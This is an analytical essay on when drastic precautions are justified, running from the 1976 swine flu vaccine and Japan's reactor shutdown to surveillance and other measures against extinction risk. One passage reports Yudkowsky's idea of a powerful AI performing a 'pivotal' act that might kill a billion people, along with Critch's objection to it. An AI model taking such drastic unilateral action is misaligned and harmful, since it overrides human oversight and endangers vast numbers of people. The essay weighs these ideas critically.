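About 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, when officials suspended the programme. Doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, and six of the patients had died. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The pandemic never came. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme and paid a further $83 million to people who had sued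 it.

Given what officials knew, vaccination was still probably better than doing nothing. The influenza pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans. A vaccination programme that prevented half the deaths in a similar pandemic would have saved about 16,500 people. If the vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome at the higher of the two rates, and about 6 percent of patients died, as in the early reports, vaccinating everyone would have killed about 110 people. On average, the programme would then have saved more lives than it took if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.7 percent. The decision was proportionate because officials had good reason to think the chance was higher than that and no reason to expect the side effect.

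It is less clear that the vaccination programme was necessary. At a meeting of the government's vaccine advisers, one member suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have let the government decide later whether to vaccinate, and he urged caution about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. According to Hansen and Tickner, the minutes record no real discussion of his idea. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, and a few colleagues apparently rejected it during a break. Sencer then wrote a memorandum that set out four options, ranging from no action to a full government programme, but did not include stockpiling.

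Sencer's reason was that distributing the vaccine would take too long. In 1957 people had received only about a quarter of the doses before the epidemic became widespread. Using the same numbers as before, if the chance of a pandemic was 2 percent, stockpiling would have led to fewer deaths than immediate vaccination as long as the delay lost less than a third of the vaccine's benefit. If the chance was 10 percent, that limit would have been only about 6 percent.

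The pace of the programme gives some support to Sencer. It started in October and took about ten weeks to reach a fifth of the population, and an epidemic can spread across a country in that time. People would have been keener to get vaccinated during a real pandemic, and the stockpile could have been kept in local clinics, but there would still have been some delay.

However, officials had options between vaccinating everyone and vaccinating nobody, such as vaccinating the most vulnerable people first and storing the remaining doses. Among four million vaccinated people, there would have been 20 to 40 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, compared with fewer than four in an unvaccinated group of the same size. That difference might have revealed the side effect after a tenth of the injections actually given. Sencer may have been right that storing all the vaccine until it was needed would have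 been too slow, but he never had to show this, or show that every intermediate option would also have failed.

Hansen and Tickner think that, even in hindsight, the mass vaccination was not obviously the wrong decision. This seems fair as a judgment of the officials' estimate of the threat, but it is less fair to the person who proposed a milder measure and got no proper answer.

### Is delay the commoner mistake?

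Steel also defends precaution on historical grounds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that if people have systematically made serious errors of one type, they should look for a way to correct them. He finds such a pattern in environmental policy, where governments have often done serious, lasting harm by delaying for years, while harmful rushes to regulate have been relatively rare. The precautionary principle is supposed to correct this imbalance.

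Steel also examined cases that critics describe as excessive precaution. In many of them, governments had not regulated anything. Where they had, the measures were mostly limited, did little harm and were fairly easy to reverse, like the label on saccharin.

He also offers an explanation for the pattern. In a typical case, an influential company or industry gains something now, while the harm is uncertain or will fall on people who are far away or not yet born. The company knows more about its product than anyone else and has a strong incentive to argue for delay. Hansen and Tickner add that an agency that admits to a problem has to act, and may face accusations of acting too late. Some companies have also recruited scientists and media experts to cast doubt on any evidence against their products, whether or not the danger is real. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less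 precaution?*, resistance also comes from scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

This explanation is more convincing than the count of cases, because neither side chose a representative sample. According to the introduction to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the first volume covered "a selection" of hazards. The editors were studying failures to act in time, so they would be expected to find many. The examples of alleged false alarms were collected largely by people who wanted to show that governments regulate too much.

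A fair count would follow every warning that scientists gave in, say, 1960, including those that officials rightly ignored, which hardly anybody writes about. Suppose scientists gave 1,000 equally weak warnings and 20 turned out to be true. If officials ignored all 1,000, a historian could later write 20 shocking case studies of missed threats. But acting on every warning would have meant responding to 980 false alarms, and whether that was worthwhile would depend on what each precaution cost and how much harm it prevented.

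Many of the missed threats were not like this, though. The European Environment Agency distinguishes consequences that nobody could have foreseen from cases in which officials ignored "loud and late" warnings. Officials who did nothing despite strong evidence can't excuse themselves by pointing out that most early warnings are false. A greater willingness to act on warnings would not have helped where nobody could have foreseen the harm. Steel's case is therefore strongest for the loud warnings.

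Both kinds of mistake can also stay hidden. Nobody can list the useful medicines companies abandoned because testing was too expensive, or the chemicals now harming people in ways doctors haven't noticed.

Even if Steel is right about the pattern, it mostly supports mild early precautions. He found that excessive precautions had usually cost little, but that was because governments had usually chosen labels and limited restrictions. Closing whole industries in response to the same warnings would have made the false alarms much more expensive. The history of saccharin therefore supports putting labels on suspicious products, but not measures as drastic as sealing towns.

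His explanation also applies less well when the danger is vivid and the public is frightened, because politicians then have a strong incentive to act and to be seen to act. In 1976 Ford was running for election, and he would have taken most of the blame if a pandemic had killed thousands of people while the vaccine sat in a warehouse.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

After an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in 2011, all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating, and electricity companies burned more fossil fuel instead.

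Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, studied what happened when fossil fuels replaced nuclear power. Electricity became more expensive, so people used less of it. Some must have heated their homes less, and the researchers found that more people died during very cold weather as a result.

It is usually hard to tell whether expensive electricity causes deaths. For example, a cold winter can raise prices by increasing demand, and the cold itself also kills people. After the accident, prices rose for a reason unrelated to the weather or people's health, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the price. The extra deaths also came during very cold weather. If Japan's ageing population had caused them, deaths should have risen in mild weather too.

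*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that higher electricity prices had killed more people than the accident. The abstract of the 2021 version reports the deaths from cold but no longer makes this comparison.

The comparison is less informative than it sounds because it depends on which deaths are counted as part of the accident. The Japanese government has attributed only one death to radiation from the plant, so almost any harmful policy would look worse than the radiation. But Japanese authorities have also certified more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture as related to the disaster, including deaths among people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami. Most of the dead were old, and many had become ill during the evacuation or lost their usual medical care. Deaths from the nuclear evacuation could count as part of the accident,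 since it caused the evacuation, or as harm done by precaution, since the evacuation was itself a drastic measure, like the relocation after Chernobyl.

It would be more useful to compare the shutdown with its alternatives, but that requires knowing how many deaths it prevented. The shutdown may have been justified if it prevented another meltdown. Nobody knows whether it did, because once a reactor is switched off, nobody can observe whether it would have failed or run safely for the next five years.

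The government had milder options. It could have kept the reactors most exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis closed and let the others restart as soon as they passed an inspection. It could also have subsidised winter heating for old and poor people. Both options would have been difficult, since inspections take time and Japan was short of electricity. But people died because they couldn't or didn't heat their homes, and subsidies would have prevented some of those deaths even if every reactor had stayed closed.

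The shutdown would not count as a false alarm in the study of the 88 cases, because nobody has shown that the other reactors were safe. But a precaution against a real danger can still do more harm than a milder precaution. The necessity requirement is meant to prevent this mistake, and a study that counts only false alarms will not include it.

### When prevention works

If a government acts and no disaster follows, either the threat was false or the measure worked. A successful precaution can therefore look needless afterwards, as Rainey and Giubilini said of lockdowns. In 1994, seven years after governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a book by Bast and colleagues presented ozone depletion as a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner classify it as a real risk.

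A council that acts and then sees no epidemic may learn little about whether it needed to act. Suppose again that there is a 20 percent chance of a deadly infection, and that an infection always causes an epidemic unless the council stops it. If the council does nothing and no epidemic follows, it knows there was no infection. If it seals the town instead, it stops 95 percent of infections from causing an epidemic. Out of 100 sealed towns, the 80 without an infection will stay healthy, and so will 19 of the 20 with one. The chance that a healthy sealed town had an infection is therefore 19 out of 99, or about 19 percent, which is barely different from the 20 percent the council started with. The more effective a measure is, the less the council can learn from its success about whether it was needed.

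Officials can misrepresent any false alarm as successful prevention, because in both cases the catastrophe doesn't happen. To support a claim of prevention, they need evidence that doesn't depend on the outcome in the place they protected.

Places that took no precautions can help show whether an alarm was false. The swine flu of 1976 did not reappear anywhere in the world the following winter. Vaccinating 40 million Americans could not have prevented a pandemic in countries that had no such programme, so this was a false alarm rather than a successful prevention. Such comparisons work only if the other places faced the same threat, which is why critics and defenders of COVID-19 restrictions can draw different conclusions from the same countries.

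Researchers can also examine the threat directly, as the council's laboratory could in the town. For example, they can find out whether acid rain damages trees by studying the trees it has already reached, without waiting for all the forests to die.

A measure that covers everyone at once makes both kinds of evidence harder to get. If a government restricts a chemical in some regions first, it can compare them with the rest of the country. Starting gradually may therefore also let officials tell later whether they overreacted. But it leaves some people unprotected for the sake of the comparison, which is hard to defend if the danger is grave and officials have enough of a cheap remedy for everyone.

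### Disasters without precedent

Most of this evidence comes from products and pollutants. Governments have dealt with hundreds of suspicious chemicals, and if they misjudge one, they can often restrict it later and treat the next one more carefully. Insurers rely on the same kind of repetition, and can set a fair price for fire insurance because there are many fires every year. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall, and before him Chisholm and Clarke, argued that this method doesn't suit catastrophes outside ordinary human experience. We can't tell from eighty-eight old controversies whether the chance of a new disaster is one in a thousand or one in a million.

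These cases also can't show that precautions against a worldwide catastrophe would do little harm. Most of the false alarms did limited harm because the measures were limited or people had alternatives. A measure drastic enough to stop a worldwide catastrophe might not be limited, and it might leave people without alternatives. In the swine flu and corn blight cases, officials acted on a very large scale and the consequences surprised them. Hansen and Tickner draw on these cases to advise particular care with anything new that people introduce on a large scale. This advice should apply to precautions as much as to products.

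Societies recovered from the threats they missed in the past, but that is no reason to expect them to recover from a much larger one. They usually respond to a missed threat by regulating late and doing better next time, which requires enough people and institutions to survive the first time.

The old cases can show how officials behave when they are unsure. They may delay because an industry wants them to, or settle on one measure before anyone has compared it with the others. These habits probably don't disappear when the stakes rise. Officials may also trust a theory more than it deserves. In 1976, one reason to expect a pandemic was the theory that major influenza epidemics came every eleven years. It fitted the American epidemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968 perfectly, but those were only three dates. For a disaster that has never happened, there are no dates to check a theory against, so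 it is even easier to find one that seems to predict the disaster or rule it out.

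## Extreme measures against risks of human extinction

Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from the failure, and the loss might include everybody who would otherwise have been born. Some philosophers think this justifies enormous sacrifices for even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. If they are right, the preference for milder measures would hardly matter when dealing with extinction risks.

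### Counting future lives

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all future human history, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war.

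In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) calculates how many lives a small reduction in extinction risk could save. If a billion people could live on Earth sustainably for a billion years, and each lived about a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also finds it plausible that anything that reduces the risk even slightly has a very high expected value.

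This calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whether the person already exists or might be born in a million years. Someone who counts only the roughly eight billion people alive today gets much smaller numbers.

| Reduction in extinction risk | Lives saved on average, counting people alive today | Lives saved on average, counting 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|
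| One percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| A millionth of a percentage point | 80 | 100 million |

A measure that actually reduced the risk of human extinction by a percentage point could justify a great deal of harm even if future people counted for nothing. Counting future people makes the most difference to the argument when the reduction is tiny.

Bostrom's *maxipok* rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. By an existential catastrophe he means that intelligent life from Earth dies out too early, or that it survives but permanently loses most of its potential. He offers maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and says it is "not a principle of absolute validity", because there are other moral ends. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research organisation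 Forethought, rejects maxipok even for people who give priority to the distant future, arguing that many other projects have a similar expected value.

Bostrom uses the rule mainly to decide where altruistic effort would do the most good. That use doesn't justify harming people. Someone may give money to asteroid research instead of a hospital, but that doesn't entitle them to close the hospital to pay for the research.

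Tiny reductions in risk are also hard to estimate. Bostrom points out that when scientists calculate a very small risk, the chance of a serious mistake in their calculation may be much larger than the risk itself. The same is true of the benefits of a precaution. Nobody can calculate the effect of a treaty or a police force on the risk of human extinction to within a millionth of a percentage point, and it may be unclear whether the effect is good or bad. If that is unclear, a large possible loss gives no clear reason to act, as with the cordon that might backfire.

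### If the danger continues

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, Bostrom's way of adding up lives, but doubts that reducing the risk is worth as much as Bostrom claims. If humanity escapes extinction this century, it could still go extinct in the next, and the higher the risk in later centuries, the less future humanity can expect to gain by surviving this one.

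In his simplest model, each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v if the risk is 20 percent per century and 999v if it is 0.1 percent.

In this model, a measure that halves the risk this century but doesn't affect later centuries is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was originally 20 percent or 2 percent. Halving the larger risk lowers the chance of extinction by ten times as much, but the future it protects is on average a tenth as long. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century.

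Thorstad tries to make the model more favourable to Bostrom's conclusion by assuming that the value of a century grows with the square of time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth nearly 50,000 times as much as the present century if the risk is 0.2 percent, but only 4.5 times as much if the risk is 20 percent. So people who are very alarmed about extinction have less reason to think that reducing the risk has astronomical value.

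They can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend a lot on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die anyway. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk per century for two centuries and a 0.01 percent risk per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth three centuries.

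Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so quickly. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the main risks come from new technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it.

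His argument is strong against drastic measures that would reduce the risk by a tiny amount, but weaker against those with large effects. In the simplest model, lowering this century's risk from 20 to 19 percent is worth a twentieth of a century of human life, which could justify a lot of hardship.

The argument also makes permanent measures look better than temporary ones. If the risk is 20 percent per century, a 90 percent cut is worth 0.9 centuries if it lasts only for this century and 45 centuries if it applies to every century. However, a permanent measure is extremely drastic because nobody can undo it.

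### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what such a permanent measure might look like. He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might ban physics research, but somebody would rediscover or leak the secret. Governments also couldn't remove all the glass and metal. Before long, some of the few people who wanted to destroy a city would do it.

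Real nuclear bombs require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom thinks this was luck, and that a later invention might be easier to misuse. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point have capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

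- States have a limited ability to stop individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts.
- There is no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom sets the bar below extinction because he thinks disasters of this size may be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

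Bostrom starts with relatively mild measures. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in some biological laboratories, license amateur biologists, and let only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. They could also slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. But these measures would protect against only some inventions. Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would not help much either. Bostrom suggests that halving that number might reduce the risk from weapons that anyone could use by only 5 or 10 percent, because one such person might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

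He concludes that a *general* ability to prevent such disasters would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. To show how far the policing might go, he describes a world in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officials can send police or a drone. Global governance would deal with dangers from states themselves, such as a weapon that gave a great advantage to whoever struck first.

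Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis provides a reason for more surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to its probability. He warns that surveillance could protect despots and silence people with unpopular beliefs, and that a bad world government might never allow anyone to replace it. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

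Bostrom also limits the powers that the argument supports. Police would need to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, and a global institution would need to settle disputes that could otherwise devastate civilisation. Neither would need control over ordinary politics. But he admits that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower imposing the necessary measures on everyone else would be enough.

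Whether governments need worldwide surveillance rather than checks on laboratories depends heavily on their goal. If they want to be safe from every possible invention, only the most drastic measures are effective, so there is no milder effective option to prefer. If they want protection from the dangers that scientists can currently identify, licensing and monitoring laboratories might provide most of it. Choosing the broader goal therefore needs its own justification, including evidence that the extra dangers are likely enough to matter.

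Bostrom's best argument for the broader goal is that the world might have only hours or days to control a dangerous invention after discovering it, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Agreements between states are also slow, and decades of effort during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament. He therefore considers building the system in advance but using it far below its full capacity.

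This looks like the staged plan for the town, in which the council prepares a cordon while it isolates the sick. But a prepared cordon does almost no harm until somebody uses it, whereas Bostrom concedes that even a surveillance system on standby would make oppression more likely. Governments could prepare in ways that are harder to abuse, such as monitoring disease outbreaks more closely, which Bostrom also recommends.

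Bostrom also mentions that governments might detain anyone who, on unreliable evidence, seemed more than 1 percent likely to try to destroy a city. He doesn't recommend this, but he expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The number of lives at stake might make such detention proportionate, but it would still be unnecessary if the police could watch the suspects at home just as reliably.

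### Who decides

The strongest objections to such measures are political. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the study of existential risk has relied too much on a small group of people with unusual values. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes failing to reach a highly advanced technological future. By that definition, a world that lived peacefully and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would count as a catastrophe. Many people would disagree, but they would still have to live with the measures meant to prevent it.

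Cremer and Kemp use the term *response risk* for the danger that comes from the response to a threat. They worry most about emergency powers, which may last longer than the emergency. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to disasters by asserting their own authority, although mass panic among the public is largely a myth. They cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had more deaths, even after the researchers allowed for the severity and size of the disaster. This suggests that emergency powers may increase deaths, but governments may use more of them when a disaster is going badly for other reasons.

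Cremer and Kemp's closest example to an existential threat is nuclear weapons. The United States responded to them with heavy secrecy and gave the president alone the power to launch an attack. Cremer and Kemp think this made the country less democratic without necessarily making it safer. They raise a similar problem with mass surveillance, because the powerful states, armies and large technology companies that create many of the dangers would also control the cameras.

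They are less fair to Bostrom when they call surveillance and preventive policing his "preferred solution", since he declines to say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. But he writes in the summary at the beginning of his article that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and an aspiring autocrat could quote this without his reservations.

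Cremer and Kemp would rather stop dangerous technologies than watch everyone who might use them. They cite a 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification, which seems to have discouraged further research. Bostrom thinks a halt to all technological development is hardly realistic, but he favours avoiding particularly dangerous work, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium. They therefore disagree mostly about how many technologies governments can restrict.

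As a safeguard, Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to discuss proposed policies, and the wider public to approve them. They argue that groups with diverse views make better decisions, and that voters are unlikely to accept measures that might kill many of them. This would probably prevent the worst abuses in normal times, but it may not work after an attack, when frightened voters might demand the most drastic measures available. An assembly also can't easily discuss a danger that officials have to keep secret. But citizens could decide in advance which powers a government may use, and when those powers must end.

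### The risk of severe suffering

Some ethicists give priority to preventing severe suffering on a very large scale. They would object to a measure that reduced the risk of extinction but raised the risk that billions of people would live under a cruel regime that nobody could overthrow. Such a regime might cause far more suffering than extinction would.

Even people who don't consider tyranny worse than extinction can accept part of the objection to extreme measures. Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, which he defines to include the permanent ruin of humanity's future, so permanent tyranny can count as well as extinction. Suppose a surveillance system lowers the risk of extinction from 2 to 1 percent and raises the risk of permanent tyranny from 1 to 3 percent. If the two can't both happen, the total risk rises from 3 to 4 percent,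 so maxipok counts against the system. If the risk of tyranny rises by only half a point, the total falls to 2.5 percent and maxipok favours the system, but someone who considers tyranny much worse than extinction should still reject it.

Bostrom thinks we should preserve humanity's ability to learn and change course, because we may be wrong about what makes a future good. He uses this as an argument against extinction, but it is also a reason to prefer measures that later generations can reverse.

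### How long to keep investigating

Investigating an extreme threat can also consume unlimited resources before anyone takes a drastic measure. With an ordinary risk, deciding eventually matters more than learning a little more, so an agency can set a rule for when to stop investigating. With extinction at stake, there always seems to be a good reason for one more study. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) worries that this reasoning could lead people to devote all their money and effort to a threat, even if it is very speculative.

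Steel's preference for the less costly precaution doesn't solve this problem, because officials could still choose a level of safety that would take every available resource to reach.

Munthe compares the reasoning with Pascal's wager. The mathematician Olle Häggström replies that there is better evidence for existential risks than for religious claims about hell. Munthe answers that any minimum standard of evidence would be arbitrary, and that people who care about existential risks can't consistently ignore a terrible danger just because it is uncertain. This answer seems too hasty, because people can give good evidence more weight than speculation without drawing a precise line. For example, asteroids have hit the Earth before, and astronomers know how another could.

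Munthe suggests two ways to limit the effort spent on preventing extinction. The first is to identify an option that is "good enough", such as a fair amount of research before deciding whether to use a new technology. Doing less would be careless, and doing much more would be hard to justify. This standard has to be set independently of the things at stake, because the possible loss of everything would dominate any compromise between them. For example, people should not give up clean water and functioning hospitals to prepare for a migration to other stars in case a meteorite hits the Earth. But Munthe admits that nobody has worked out what makes an option good enough.

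His other suggestion, which he finds slightly more promising, is to decide in advance when a project will end. He thinks people are more willing to start an ambitious project if it has a definite end, and they often find reasons to continue one that doesn't. The exact limit may be somewhat arbitrary, but that is easier to accept here than in self-defence, because a government that stops its research too early can usually start again.

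### When every effective measure is drastic

An ideal measure would be cheap and reliable, and would do little harm if it failed. It would spread its burdens fairly, be acceptable to people with very different moral views, and leave later generations free to choose something else. Such a measure may not exist for some risks of extinction.

"Least drastic" still has a meaning in such cases, because it compares the available measures. But the comparison may depend on which harm people want to avert. Suppose a government builds a shelter where 10,000 people could survive a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The shelter restricts nobody's freedom and might prevent extinction, which by Parfit's standard would avert most of the harm, but it would avert almost none of the harm to people alive today, since nearly all of them would still die. The shelter would also be unfair if only the rich could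 get in, and it could do harm if it took money away from preventing the disaster.

Other measures could protect everyone but might themselves cause a disaster. For example, governments could slow global warming by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Cremer and Kemp warn that if a war or other disaster stopped the spraying for a long time, temperatures would rise very quickly. A sudden stop would be less dangerous if governments started on a small scale and kept cutting emissions.

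Refusing every risky measure can be a mistake too. If spraying were the only way left to prevent something much worse, a country that blocked it until it was proved perfectly safe would be choosing the larger danger. The country should say how much risk it would accept, so that others can try to stay within that limit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, has discussed using a powerful AI for a "pivotal" task that would end the danger. He wrote that he would accept such an AI if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

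Suppose the gamble has a 50 percent chance of success, failure would kill exactly a billion people, and either outcome would end the danger. The gamble would then kill 500 million people on average. Counting only people alive today, it would be better than doing nothing if the risk of extinction was above about 6 percent. If failure would kill everyone, the risk would have to be above 50 percent. So the gamble could be proportionate if Yudkowsky's forecast is right, but it would be unnecessary if a less dangerous measure would work well enough.

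Cremer and Kemp criticise Ord for recommending research on safe AI instead of delaying, stopping or democratically controlling AI development. Their alternatives include transparency rules and moratoria. A moratorium is much more drastic than a transparency rule but much milder than Yudkowsky's gamble. A government that doubted transparency rules would be enough could prepare a moratorium in advance. Whether either would work in time is a factual question, and people who disagree about it will disagree about which measure is the least drastic one that would work.

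### Acting alone

If several governments can each take the same drastic measure alone, and each judges the threat for itself, the most alarmed or most optimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*.

Suppose five governments can each start spraying particles into the atmosphere, and spraying would do more harm than good. Each government has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it should spray, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so there is about a 41 percent chance that at least one will spray. With 20 governments, that chance rises to about 88 percent, even though each government is still only 10 percent likely to make the mistake.

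A joint decision makes it much less likely that governments will spray when doing so would do more harm than good. But if spraying would do more good than harm, and each of the five governments has a 10 percent chance of missing this, requiring all five to agree makes them more likely to reject spraying by mistake.

| Who has to agree | Chance of spraying when it is harmful | Chance of not spraying when it is beneficial |
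|---|---|---|
| Any one government | 41 percent | 0.001 percent |
| Three of the five | 0.9 percent | 0.9 percent |
| All five | 0.001 percent | 41 percent |

The voting rule matters more when the measure is drastic. If a mistaken measure did 2 units of harm, letting each government act alone would lead to an average loss of 0.8 units, and a majority vote would prevent nearly all of it. If it did 1,000 units of harm, the average loss would be about 410 units if governments acted alone and about 9 under a majority vote. For a mild measure, the delay caused by a vote might easily do more than 0.8 units of harm. It therefore makes sense to let each government monitor diseases or inspect its own laboratories, but to require a joint decision before anyone alters the climate.

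The vote helps less if the governments all make the same mistake, for example because they rely on the same faulty report. They would do better to commission separate reports and share the evidence before they vote.

A plan to act alone can also make the threat worse. The AI researcher Andrew Critch raised this objection to pivotal acts. If a company plans to use force to stop everyone else from building AI, others have reason to fear it and become less willing to cooperate. The same objection applies to pre-emptive attacks by states. According to Cremer and Kemp, Bostrom has argued that if no treaty controls a technology that could cause extinction, the decision to develop it should count as an act of aggression and would justify infringing a country's sovereignty. If each state can decide for itself which technologies could cause extinction, the most frightened state may attack a country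 whose research is harmless.

When there is no time for a vote, or a government can't reveal what it knows, it can still ask why others with similar evidence have not acted. If they have probably considered the same measure and rejected it, the government has a reason to think its own judgment is mistaken.
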